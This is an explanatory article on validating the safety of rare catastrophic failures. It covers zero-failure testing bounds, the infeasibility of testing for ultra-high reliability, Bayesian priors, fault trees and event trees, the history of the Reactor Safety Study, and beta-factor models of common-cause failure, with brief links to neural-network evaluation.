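# Validating safety with mechanistic models instead of observed failures

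## Why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

Safety validation means showing, before a system goes into service, that it will fail dangerously no more often than society is willing to accept. Engineers have two broad methods. One is outcome sampling, which means running the system many times, or watching it in use, and counting the failures. The other is building a mechanistic model, which derives the system's failures from its parts, their interactions and the laws that govern them. Outcome sampling is better for most products because it requires few assumptions about their inner workings. It is inadequate for catastrophic or irreversible failures, because these must be rare from the start, before there are any to count.

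This problem arose early in nuclear power. In *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg considered a reactor with an estimated failure rate of about 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, per year. He wrote that measuring that rate directly would require building about 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Even then, only one failure would be expected. Weinberg also distrusted the estimate, since nobody could prove that the analysts had thought of every way a reactor can fail.

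The same limits of outcome sampling now apply to neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, because developers judge their safety largely by running them and looking at what they do. A network turns an input, such as a text or an image, into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the fixed numbers used in that arithmetic, and its activations are the values it computes for a particular input. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs on a large body of examples score well. The input distribution is the relative frequency of the different inputs a network receives, and it can differ between training, testing and use.

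### Units, conditional probability and independence

A failure probability means little without a unit. Engineers state a probability of failure per demand for equipment that operates only when needed, such as a reactor's shutdown system, and a rate per hour or per year for equipment that runs continuously. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives examples of both: 10⁻³ per demand for the software in the primary protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft flight control. The number of demands in a given period links the two units. A device that fails once in a thousand demands has about a one in a thousand chance of failing in a year with one demand, and nearly a one in ten chance in a year with a hundred.

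The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the chance of A when B has happened, and it equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). Two events are independent if knowing about one does not change the chance of the other. An engineer can multiply their separate chances to get the chance of both only if they are independent. If two pumps each fail once in a thousand demands and their failures are independent, both will fail once in a million demands. If they are in the same room and usually fail because of a flood, the chance of losing both is close to one in a thousand.

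### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a tester runs N independent trials, each with the same unknown failure probability p, and sees no failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^N. A large p would make it very unlikely, so the tester looks for the value of p at which the chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

This is the exact upper limit, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives it in the same form for small clinical trials. Taking logarithms simplifies it to roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented this rule to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no complications. A surgeon with 300 such operations can rule out, at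 95% confidence, a complication rate above one in a hundred, but cannot rule out lower rates.

To claim a failure probability below one in a million with 95% confidence, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. At 99% confidence, the number rises to about 4.6 million. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) shows in its tables that the same multipliers apply to hours of continuous running. A claim of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour takes 300,000 failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or 34 years on a single unit. If one failure occurs in N trials, the 95% limit rises from 3/N to about 4.7/N, so the tester needs over 50% more trials in total to support the same claim.

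The 95% means that if the true failure probability were higher than 3/N, a run with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true probability has a 95% chance of being below 3/N, and the true probability might well be zero.

Testing is a practical way to establish modest failure rates. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand at 99% confidence takes 46,000 demands without a failure, and Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of that size on the Sizewell B software. Testing stops being practical when the claimed rate is a few powers of ten lower.

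### A million years of testing

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test a system against the aircraft requirement. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission. If its failure rate is constant, its mean time to failure is 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹), or about 10¹⁰ hours. If testers run n copies, replace any that fail, and stop after r failures, the expected duration is the mean time to failure multiplied by r/n. Observing one failure would take, on average, about 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli added that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

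Even those figures understate the testing needed, because they are expected times to a single failure, which is weak evidence about a rate. Butler and Finelli also designed a statistical test that would wrongly reject a good system 5% of the time and wrongly pass a system ten times worse 1 or 2% of the time. It needs three failures, and with 10,000 copies it lasts 342 years. The 3/N rule gives the same total running time, since showing the target rate with 95% confidence takes 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without a failure.

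Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and a program that mishandles an input will do so every time the same circumstances recur. Littlewood attributes the uncertainty to the environment, since nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next arrive. If a program fails on a fraction p of its inputs and receives K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is approximately 1 − e^(−pKt) for small p. A flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 inputs in ten hours. To meet the requirement, it may fail on no more than about 2.8 of every 10¹⁵ inputs.

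Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently in use. Butler and Finelli found that, at a tenth of a second per test, a program receiving one input a month would need 16 days of testing to reach the same level, and one receiving an input every hour would need about 32 years. Flight control systems receive inputs frequently, so faster testing helps them little.

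### Why fixing bugs does not shorten the wait

Programmers usually test a program, remove the bugs they find and test it again, so the program improves as testing goes on. A reliability growth model fits a curve to that improvement and extends it. The aim is to predict the reliability of the final version without testing it for a million years.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One of the programs, A1, failed on 98% of inputs after the removal of its first bug and on about 0.08% after the sixth. According to a straight line fitted to the logarithms of those rates, each repair cuts the failure rate by a factor of about four. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft requirement. But the 23rd would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so at a tenth of a second per input, the expected wait for that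 bug is 340,000 years. For the last bug in each of the other five programs, the expected wait is between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that a trend measured on six points continues for another eleven powers of ten, which is the model's most doubtful assumption.

Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them brings less improvement. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running. In a command and control system he examined, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

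He thought another objection was more serious for safety systems because it holds at any level of reliability. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it might be than the old one. The history before the repair contains no information about the new fault. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count clean trials from zero, so the 3/N bound applies again. Retraining a neural network to remove a bad behaviour can change many weights at once, so the case for restarting the count seems at least as strong there.

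### What prior knowledge can add

A Bayesian analysis treats the failure rate as uncertain. The analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to each possible rate, and updates it as the system accumulates hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used such an argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* and concluded that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of surviving another t₀ hours.

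The derivation starts with equal weight on every failure rate λ. A system with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after t₀ hours without a failure, each rate's weight is proportional to that probability. Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over those weights gives t₀ / (t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. For the chance of failure on the next 10-hour flight to be 10⁻⁹, t₀ must be about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, which Butler and Finelli also found by a different method.

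Giving every rate equal weight is only one way to express ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that when an event has never occurred, different "ignorance" priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. Weighting each rate by one over its square root, another common choice, changes the 50% above to 71%. The paper recommends putting everything known about the system into the prior, and adds that deliberately pessimistic bounds may backfire when used in later calculations.

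A strong enough prior lets an engineer claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ after modest testing. But nearly all the support for that claim then comes from the prior, so the engineer has to justify the prior. If nobody has seen the failure happen, the justification has to come from something else, most plausibly knowledge of how the system is built.

### Test conditions and conditions of use

The arithmetic so far assumes that tests resemble use. Ladkin and Littlewood require the distribution of inputs in future use to be identical to the distribution in the record, not just similar. They describe software with a maintenance mode in which the program stops doing its proper job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and that combination never occurs in the supplier's operating history. If a new customer's plant occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, however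 many failure-free hours the supplier has recorded.

Hidden dependencies cause the same problem. In another case Ladkin and Littlewood describe, a developer assured assessors that a program did not use GPS signals, but it stopped working soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. Ladkin and Littlewood also require that testers detect every failure and that nothing left in memory from one trial affects the next. Few real programs strictly meet the memory condition, though resetting the program to a known state between trials can often fix this.

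Cheaper computing has changed which of these limits is reached first. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged their basic message still valid after twenty years. By then, simulation had made very long test runs affordable, but the doubt was now whether the simulated environment and the program that checks the results were correct. They also rejected a common reading of their work, that testing can never support a claim better than 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system and the money available.

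Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that testing can go far beyond that limit for small programs. He estimated that a modest 32-core computer could test, within a day, all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs to a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three on-off flags. Once every input has been tested, the input distribution no longer matters. Exhaustive testing isn't feasible for a program that reads text, because ten words chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 already make about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs.

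In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that avionics requires, but questions whether the software needs to be that reliable. As Ladkin and Littlewood summarise his argument, outside safeguards stop some software failures from becoming accidents, and engineers correct faults as they appear in service, so the expected number of accidents stays bounded. This depends on early failures being survivable and on people being able to repair the system afterwards, so the argument offers little for irreversible failures.

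### Deducing failure from parts

Weinberg's reactor analysts had never seen the accident whose probability they were estimating, but they had data on ion chambers, transistors and control rod bearings, because people had tested many of them. With a mechanistic model, analysts can deduce how often a whole system will fail from data on parts that fail often enough to count, or on materials whose behaviour follows known laws.

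Littlewood gives a small example based on reactor protection. A complex software system does the main work, and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. Suppose that testing supports a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand for the software. Suppose also that the backup is simple enough for engineers to attempt a proof of its correctness, after which they allow a 1 in 100 chance that it still contains a flaw. Assume the worst about such a flaw, namely that it defeats the backup on exactly those demands where the software fails. Then

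P(both fail) = P(software fails | backup flawed) × P(backup flawed).

If the software's failures are independent of whether the backup has a flaw, the probability that the software fails on a demand and the backup is flawed is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or one in a million. Demonstrating a failure probability that low by testing alone, at 99% confidence, would take 4.6 million demands on the combined system without a failure. This approach takes 46,000 on the software, plus the proof.

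The engineers need about a hundred times less testing, but they now rely on some assumptions. One is that failures are independent, which Butler and Finelli considered reasonable for electrically isolated hardware but not for design mistakes. Another is that the model includes every scenario that matters, which was Weinberg's concern. If either assumption is false, the model can produce a very low estimate that is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the estimate alone.

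*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is conditional on the argument being sound. Suppose a calculation yields 10⁻⁹, but there is one chance in a thousand that it rests on a serious mistake, in which case the true probability is 10⁻³. The overall probability is then about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of the mistake. Refining the 10⁻⁹ would barely change the total, so engineers have to work on the model's assumptions instead. In a plant with thousands of components, they must first set out those assumptions in a form other engineers can check, which is the purpose of a fault tree.

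## Fault trees and event trees

Building a fault tree is one step in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a structured estimate of what can go wrong in a system, how likely it is and what would follow. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, traces this three-part definition of risk to a 1981 article by John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan. Analysts start by listing the events that could set off an accident. They follow each one through the success or failure of the safeguards, work out how each safeguard could fail, and then estimate how likely each event and failure is. The imaginary plant below is small enough to analyze by hand.

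### Initiating events and event trees

An initiating event is a disturbance that the safeguards must respond to, such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power. In the imaginary plant, the initiating event is a loss of normal cooling, which happens about once in a hundred years, or 0.01 times a year. Emergency cooling should then start. If emergency cooling fails, the fuel melts, and water sprays should wash radioactive particles out of the air inside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor.

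An event tree sets this out as a branching diagram. It begins with the initiating event and splits at each safeguard into a branch for success and a branch for failure. Here the tree has three ends: the fuel stays cool, the fuel melts and the sprays work, or the fuel melts and the sprays fail. Each route from start to end is an accident sequence. The frequency of the worst one is

f(sequence) = f(initiating event) × P(cooling fails) × P(sprays fail | cooling has failed).

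The last term is a conditional probability because whatever stopped the cooling may also have stopped the sprays.

Most plants never need their emergency cooling, so nobody has counted how often it fails when needed. Analysts instead calculate the probability of failure from a fault tree.

### Gates and basic events

A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event, called the top event. The analyst asks what would immediately cause it, asks the same about each cause, and stops at basic events, which are failures simple enough to have data on. NASA's manual on the method, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), advises stopping at the highest level for which data exist, usually a major component such as a pump or a motor-operated valve. Breaking such a component down further tends to produce wrong or much more uncertain probabilities.

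Gates join the events. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs does, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. For two inputs,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

The second formula reduces to P(A) × P(B) only when the two events are independent. Every event in the tree also has to be all or nothing, so someone has to decide whether a pump that delivers half its normal flow counts as working or failed.

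A fault tree contains only the failures its analysts considered realistic. Stamatelatos and colleagues list what analysts commonly leave out. Analysts omit pipes and wiring between components because these fail much less often than the components do. They omit conditions outside the design because the components are not meant to operate in them. They also omit human errors of commission, which are unforeseen actions, because the possible actions are almost unlimited. Failure data can show whether pipes and wiring are that reliable, but the reasons for the other two omissions don't show that the omitted conditions and actions are rare.

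### Minimal cut sets and the rare-event approximation

The emergency cooling has two pumps, A and B, and either one is enough. Both run on a single power supply, P. Cooling therefore fails if A and B both fail or if P fails.

A cut set is any combination of basic events that causes the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. The combination of A, B and P is a cut set, but not a minimal one, because P alone causes the top event. The minimal cut sets here are {A, B} and {P}. In a large tree, a computer finds them with Boolean algebra, where + means OR and · means AND, using rules such as X·X = X and X + X·Y = X. Two trees that look different can have the same minimal cut sets, in which case they describe the same failures.

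To get the probability of the top event, analysts usually multiply the probabilities within each minimal cut set and add up the results:

P(top) ≈ Σᵢ P(Mᵢ), where P(Mᵢ) = P(E₁) × P(E₂) × … × P(Eₖ).

Mᵢ is a minimal cut set and E₁ to Eₖ are its basic events. Adding the cut sets' probabilities is called the rare-event approximation. It ignores the chance that two cut sets occur together, which is negligible when each is unlikely. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider it accurate to about 10% when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1, and recommend a better method if the cut sets' probabilities add up to more than 0.1. Three cut sets with a probability of 0.4 each, for example, would give a total of 1.2, which is impossible for a probability.

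Ignoring the overlaps can only make the sum too high, so engineers call it conservative. But the products being summed assume that failures are independent. If failures tend to occur together, the products are too low, possibly by a lot, and the overall estimate may not be conservative.

Some large fault trees have more than a million minimal cut sets, and programs discard those with probabilities below a cutoff such as 10⁻¹². A binary decision diagram instead splits the failures into combinations that cannot occur together, so adding their probabilities gives an exact total. Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest using both techniques, because cut sets give engineers a list of specific failures to check and prevent.

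### Two pumps and a power supply

Suppose each pump fails on 0.003 of demands and the power supply is unavailable on 0.00001 of them. Then

P(cooling fails) ≈ 0.003 × 0.003 + 0.00001 = 0.000009 + 0.00001 = 0.000019 per demand.

The ignored overlap is about 10⁻¹⁰, which is negligible. With 0.01 demands a year, the failure frequency is 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or about one failure in five million plant-years.

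By the 3/N rule, demonstrating a failure rate of 0.000019 per demand through outcome sampling would take about 158,000 demands on the complete system without a failure. At one demand per century, that is nearly 16 million plant-years. The failure rate of a pump is much easier to measure. Engineers can start a pump on a test bench at any time, and a pump of this kind should fail about nine times in 3,000 demands, which is enough for a rough estimate.

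Part of this gain comes from the logic of the design. If the plant needed both pumps to keep the fuel cool, the minimal cut sets would be {A}, {B} and {P}, and the same three parts would give a failure probability of about 0.006, more than 300 times higher. The rest comes from assuming that the pumps fail independently. The second 0.003 in the product is an assumed value for P(B | A), which testing the pumps one at a time doesn't measure. If B always failed whenever A did, the system would fail on 0.00301 of demands, the same as with only one pump. Real pairs of pumps fall between independence and this extreme because of common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes several components fail.

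Some dependence is visible in the design, and the cut sets then account for it. Suppose the containment sprays need their own pump, S, which fails on 0.01 of demands, and draw on the same power supply P. Multiplying the two safeguards' failure probabilities as if they were independent gives 0.000019 × 0.01001, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ per demand. Boolean algebra gives a different answer:

(A·B + P)·(S + P) = A·B·S + P.

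All the other terms contain P, so P absorbs them. The probability that both safeguards fail is then 0.000009 × 0.01 + 0.00001, or about 10⁻⁵, which is 53 times the first figure. Analysts therefore combine the fault trees along an accident sequence before calculating any probabilities.

### Where the component numbers come from

The form of the data depends on how a part is used. For a part that runs continuously, the data is a failure rate λ, and the chance of failure within time t is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when λt is below 0.1. The formula assumes a constant rate, meaning that the makers have removed early defects and the part has not begun to wear out.

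A part that runs continuously and can be repaired is out of action for a fraction of the time close to λτ, where τ is the average repair time. The power supply's figure of 0.00001 would follow from one failure per hundred years and repairs that take about nine hours. A few thousand demands are too few to confirm such a small number. But a thousand similar supplies would produce about ten failures a year, so the operators could estimate it by pooling their records.

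Standby equipment can fail unnoticed between tests. If it develops faults at a rate λ and engineers test it at intervals of T, a fault goes undetected for T/2 on average, so the chance that the equipment has failed when it is needed is about λT/2. A pump that develops one such fault every 14 years on average and is tested monthly would have the failure probability of 0.003 in the example. Testing it every two weeks would roughly halve that.

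The best source of failure data is the operating record of the same component in the same role. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the alternatives below it: the record of a similar design, life tests, the supplier's own data, specialised databases and, last, standard handbooks. The data also have to describe the right kind of failure. Siriwardana's NASA training slides, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, give the example of a filter with an overall failure rate of 10⁻⁵. Most of those failures are failures to filter and only 4% are ruptures, so an analyst worried about rupture should use 4 × 10⁻⁷.

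Analysts often have a generic failure rate from many plants and a short record from their own, which they can combine by Bayesian updating. Suppose the generic rate is 0.003 failures per demand, and the analyst gives it the weight of 3 failures in 1,000 demands. If the plant's own pumps have failed once in 1,000 demands, the updated estimate is (3 + 1) / (1,000 + 1,000), or 0.002. If they have failed 50 times in 10,000 demands, the estimate is 53 / 11,000, or about 0.0048, and the generic data hardly matter. The weight given to the generic data is a judgment about how similar the other plants are. Ordinary operation soon produces enough pump failures to correct a bad choice, which is not the case for the whole-system priors discussed earlier.

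For some parts, analysts have almost no data for updating their estimates. The handbook reproduces data from a PRA of the Space Shuttle, including entries for burst disks, thin seals that give way at a set pressure. The entries show no failures and no hours of exposure, but they list a leakage rate of 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Over 217.5 hours, that rate gives a probability of 0.0055, which is higher than the pumps' 0.003. Analysts fill such gaps with expert judgment, and they are supposed to give the number a wide range to show how weak the evidence is.

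### Parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty

Even if engineers knew a pump's failure rate exactly, they could not predict which day it would fail. Siriwardana calls this aleatory uncertainty, and more data cannot reduce it. More testing or experience reduces parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the failure rate itself.

NASA's analysts express parameter uncertainty with an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. Siriwardana's chart gives an error factor of 3 to historical data on the same component in another launch vehicle, 5 to data on the same component from elsewhere in aerospace, and 15 to engineering judgment without a documented process. Analysts usually assume a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Its long upper tail pulls the mean above the median. For the Shuttle's burst disks, with an error factor of 15, the mean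 is nearly four times the median.

Monte Carlo sampling carries these ranges through to the top event. A program draws a random value for each basic event from its distribution, calculates the top-event probability, and repeats this several thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much uncertainty about the components matters for the whole system.

Sampling can also change the best estimate. If both pumps are of the same type, their failure probability q comes from the same data, so any error in it affects both. The program must then draw one value and square it. The average of q² exceeds the square of the average by exactly the variance of q. With a mean of 0.003 and an error factor of 5, the probability of the pump cut set rises from 0.000009 to about 0.000023, and the total from 0.000019 to 0.000033. The pumps still fail independently in this calculation, and the increase comes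 from uncertainty about the failure probability they share. If the power supply's figure stays fixed, the 90% range for the total runs from about 0.00001 to 0.0001.

Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the tree itself is correct. For example, one pump may not be able to cool the fuel alone, or the analysts may have missed an initiating event. Monte Carlo sampling cannot reveal such errors, because every sample uses the same tree. If one pump could not cool the fuel alone, the failure probability would be 0.006, about 60 times the top of the range just calculated. Analysts can build a second tree with a different assumption and compare the results, but only for doubts they have already thought of.

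Stamatelatos and colleagues regard top-event probabilities of 10⁻⁹ or lower as "fictitious" and take them as a sign that the analysts have missed more likely ways for the event to occur. Ord and colleagues made the same point about calculations in general, and the 10⁻⁹ threshold gives reviewers a rule of thumb for applying it.

### Importance measures

Once the tree has numbers, analysts can calculate how much each part contributes to the risk. Siriwardana describes four common measures, which give the following results for the two-pump system.

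| Measure | How it is calculated | Either pump | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely | Share of the total from cut sets that contain the part | 47% | 53% |
| Risk reduction worth | Present total ÷ total if the part never failed | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Risk achievement worth | Total if the part had certainly failed ÷ present total | 158 | About 53,000 |
| Birnbaum | Total if the part had certainly failed − total if it never failed | 0.003 | Nearly 1 |

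By the first two measures, the pumps and the power supply matter about equally, so an engineer with money for one improvement might choose whichever is cheaper. The other two measures distinguish them, because the plant still has a working safeguard when one pump is out for repair but has none without the power supply. Keeping the supply in service therefore deserves much more care than its share of the risk suggests.

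The least reliable parts are often not the most important ones. In a training example by Siriwardana, a fluid system has four valves that each fail with probability 10⁻³ and one pump that fails with probability 10⁻⁵. The valves back each other up but the pump has no backup, so the pump accounts for 62% of the total failure probability of 1.61 × 10⁻⁵. However, importance rankings omit any failure that the analysts left out of the model, and discarding small cut sets can change the order of the remaining parts.

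### From missiles to the Reactor Safety Study

Engineers wanted numbers like these well before they had a method for producing them. In 1953, a statistician at General Electric (GE), which ran the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford in Washington state, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and estimating each link separately. Bartel reports that after eight months GE found it could not produce realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, its records did not suit the calculation, and its statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields.

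A 1957 government study estimated that the worst civilian reactor accident would kill 3,400 people, but its only support for the claim that such an accident was extremely unlikely was a poll of experts. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts to calculate the probability in the mid-1960s. One used very little operating data and could rule out only accident rates above one in 500 years of operation. The other combined judgment, failure data and diagrams of the system, and estimated the probability at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, concluded that both were useless.

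Bell Labs created fault trees in 1962 for American ballistic missiles by combining decision trees with Boolean algebra, and their use spread to aerospace and reactor design. At first, engineers trusted them only to compare one design with another, because data were scarce and an unforeseen failure could make the calculated total wrong. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, this result put NASA off quantitative risk analysis until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

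Estimates could differ widely, as they did in a dispute over emergency shutdown. GE put the chance of its reactors failing to shut down when required at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A consultant who had estimated one in 1,000 included common causes such as an electrical fire. Another common cause, a manufacturing defect, had already disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany.

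In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a much larger study. Saul Levine, a member of the commission's staff, ran it from day to day. The study took three years and 70 person-years of work, and cost about four million dollars. A new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over the project and published the final report, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

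Rasmussen's team studied two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which represented the two main types of American reactor. The results were meant to apply to the 100 or so plants expected by 1980. Wellock considers the study's key innovation to be combining event trees and fault trees into one method. The event trees started from failures such as a broken cooling pipe and defined thousands of possible accident paths. The team used fault trees to estimate the failure probability of each safety system along those paths, based on data about pumps, pipes and valves and about mistakes by operators and maintenance staff. The team also analysed earthquakes, floods and tornadoes.

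Adding up the probabilities of the paths gave about a one in 20,000 chance per reactor per year of core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts. For 100 reactors, that meant a one in 200 chance each year of a core melt in at least one of them. By then, American commercial reactors of the water-cooled types in the study had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the 3/N rule, that record could only rule out rates above about one in 67 per reactor per year, so the model's estimate was about 300 times lower than any rate outcome sampling could have supported.

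To estimate the harm to the public, the team calculated the effects of 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population. They concluded that most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant, and that an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths had a probability of one in 100 million per reactor per year. They estimated that the probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. This range accounted for uncertainty in the numbers used in the model better than for errors in the model itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded that nobody could prove the study had included every important accident sequence, though it thought a serious omission unlikely.

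The core-melt estimate surprised even Rasmussen. In 1973, before his team had done much of the fault-tree work, he told the commissioners that a core melt with serious health effects had a probability of about one in a million. That figure was mostly judgment, and it matched what many experts had long assumed for a meltdown. The 1974 draft put the probability of a core melt at one in 17,000. The fault trees also shifted attention away from the accidents that designers had worried about most. A burst reactor vessel was too unlikely to add significantly to the risk, while small leaks, human errors and common-cause failures contributed most. Critics objected to the study's risk comparisons, gaps in its data and errors in its calculations. In 1979, after an outside review, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. The ranking of causes needed less precision than the overall probability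 to be useful, because an error that doubled the probability of every accident path would not have changed the ranking.

### How the NRC and NASA use PRA

American nuclear regulators now use PRA alongside older rules that require particular safety features whatever the calculated risk. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for more use of PRA wherever the methods and data allow, as a complement to defence in depth, the practice of providing several independent layers of protection. Guidance from 1998 explains how a plant's owner can use PRA to support a change to its licence conditions, and guidance from 2004 explains how to judge whether the assessment is good enough for that purpose. Plants also use PRA to evaluate fire protection. Bartel noted in 2016 that many requirements still rested on the older approach, and that the NRC had not acted on a 2012 proposal to adopt a formal framework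 based on managing risk.

At NASA, analysts repeat the assessment at each major design review and add detail as the design settles. They compare options early on, and later check the estimated probabilities of losing the crew or the mission against the programme's requirements. According to Siriwardana, the PRA team normally reports the risk of each option without recommending one, since a riskier design may have other advantages. The team runs its fault trees in SAPHIRE, a program that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC.

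The team treats a software failure that could end the mission as a single basic event, rather than building a fault tree for the software. It can then divide the estimated risk among parts of the program by lines of code. According to Siriwardana's slides, most software failures happen when a system enters conditions that its designers did not anticipate or understand well. A program has no equivalent of a pump with a known failure rate, so a fault tree would have little to combine.

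Spacecraft launches are infrequent, and relevant failure records are hard to find. Records of joint failures are especially scarce, since even a part with a long history of failing alone may rarely have failed together with its backup. NASA's analysts use figures from the nuclear industry to estimate how often similar parts on a spacecraft will fail together.

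## Dependent failures

The emergency cooling calculation multiplied 0.003 by 0.003 to get the chance that both pumps fail. Estimates of this kind go wrong most easily at the multiplication, which assumes that the pumps fail independently. If each pump's measured failure probability is too low by a factor of two, the product is too low by a factor of four, but if the pumps always failed together, it would be too low by a factor of more than 300.

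Fault trees account for links between components that are visible in the design, such as a shared power supply. As Siriwardana explains, other links arise because components share a manufacturer, a room, a maintenance crew or a set of procedures, and no diagram of the plant shows which of these will matter. Analysts represent these links by adding a basic event to the tree, such as "both pumps fail from a shared cause", and they need a probability for that event.

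### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to get that probability is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of a component's failures come from shared causes, and that each of these disables all the component's twins too. The other failures are independent. If each pump fails with probability Q, then

P(both pumps fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

With Q = 0.003 and β = 0.05, the shared-cause term is 0.05 × 0.003, or 0.00015. The independent term is 0.00285², or about 0.000008. Adding 0.00001 for the power supply gives a total of about 0.000168 per demand, roughly nine times the independent estimate of 0.000019. Shared causes account for almost 90% of the system's failures, even though only one pump failure in twenty has a shared cause.

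Dependence between the pumps changes how an engineer should reduce the risk. If the pumps failed independently, adding a third would remove almost all of their contribution to it. In the beta-factor model, a third pump leaves the common-cause term βQ unchanged and lowers the total by only 5%, whereas halving β lowers it by 44%.

The model overestimates the failure probability of larger groups, because some shared causes disable only two of three pumps. The alpha-factor model includes these partial failures through a parameter αₖ, the fraction of failure events in which exactly k components of the group fail. For a group of three components that needs at least two working, Siriwardana gives the failure probability as 3Q₁² + 3Q₂ + Q₃, where Q₁ is the probability that one particular component fails, Q₂ that a shared cause disables one particular pair, and Q₃ that it disables all three.

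### Estimating beta from plant records

A single plant has too few shared failures for useful statistics, so analysts pool records from many plants. For American reactors, Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draws on the event reports that plant owners file and on databases of equipment failures. It uses the latest 15 years of data, a compromise between reflecting recent performance and having a large enough sample.

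*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an α₂ of 0.0107 for motor-driven pumps that fail to start, which means that about 1% of failure events in a pair of such pumps disable both. Each double event contains two pump failures, so β is 2α₂ / (1 + α₂), or about 0.021. This β brings the example's total to about 0.000082, which is four times the independent estimate instead of nine. A β of 0.05 is therefore pessimistic for an average American pump, but it isn't extreme, because environmental causes such as debris or abnormal heat have an α₂ of 0.0347 and a β of nearly 0.07.

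The estimates also depend on which components analysts group together. Ma and colleagues found that the starting estimates for pumps were 40–70% lower than those for all components pooled, while those for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, were two to three times higher.

The number of events in these records is also falling. American plants had 164 shared-cause events in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020, and events that completely disabled a group of components fell from 25 to 2. The decline is good for the plants, but Ma and colleagues expect that analysts may need a new method to get meaningful estimates from so few events. The database also covers each reactor separately, so it provides little information about causes that affect neighbouring reactors together, as the tsunami did at Fukushima in 2011.

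In industries without such a database, engineers often get β from a checklist. Under the international standard IEC 61508, they score a system's design and operation and convert the score to a value of β. The accuracy of that value depends on the judgment of the experts who wrote the checklist.

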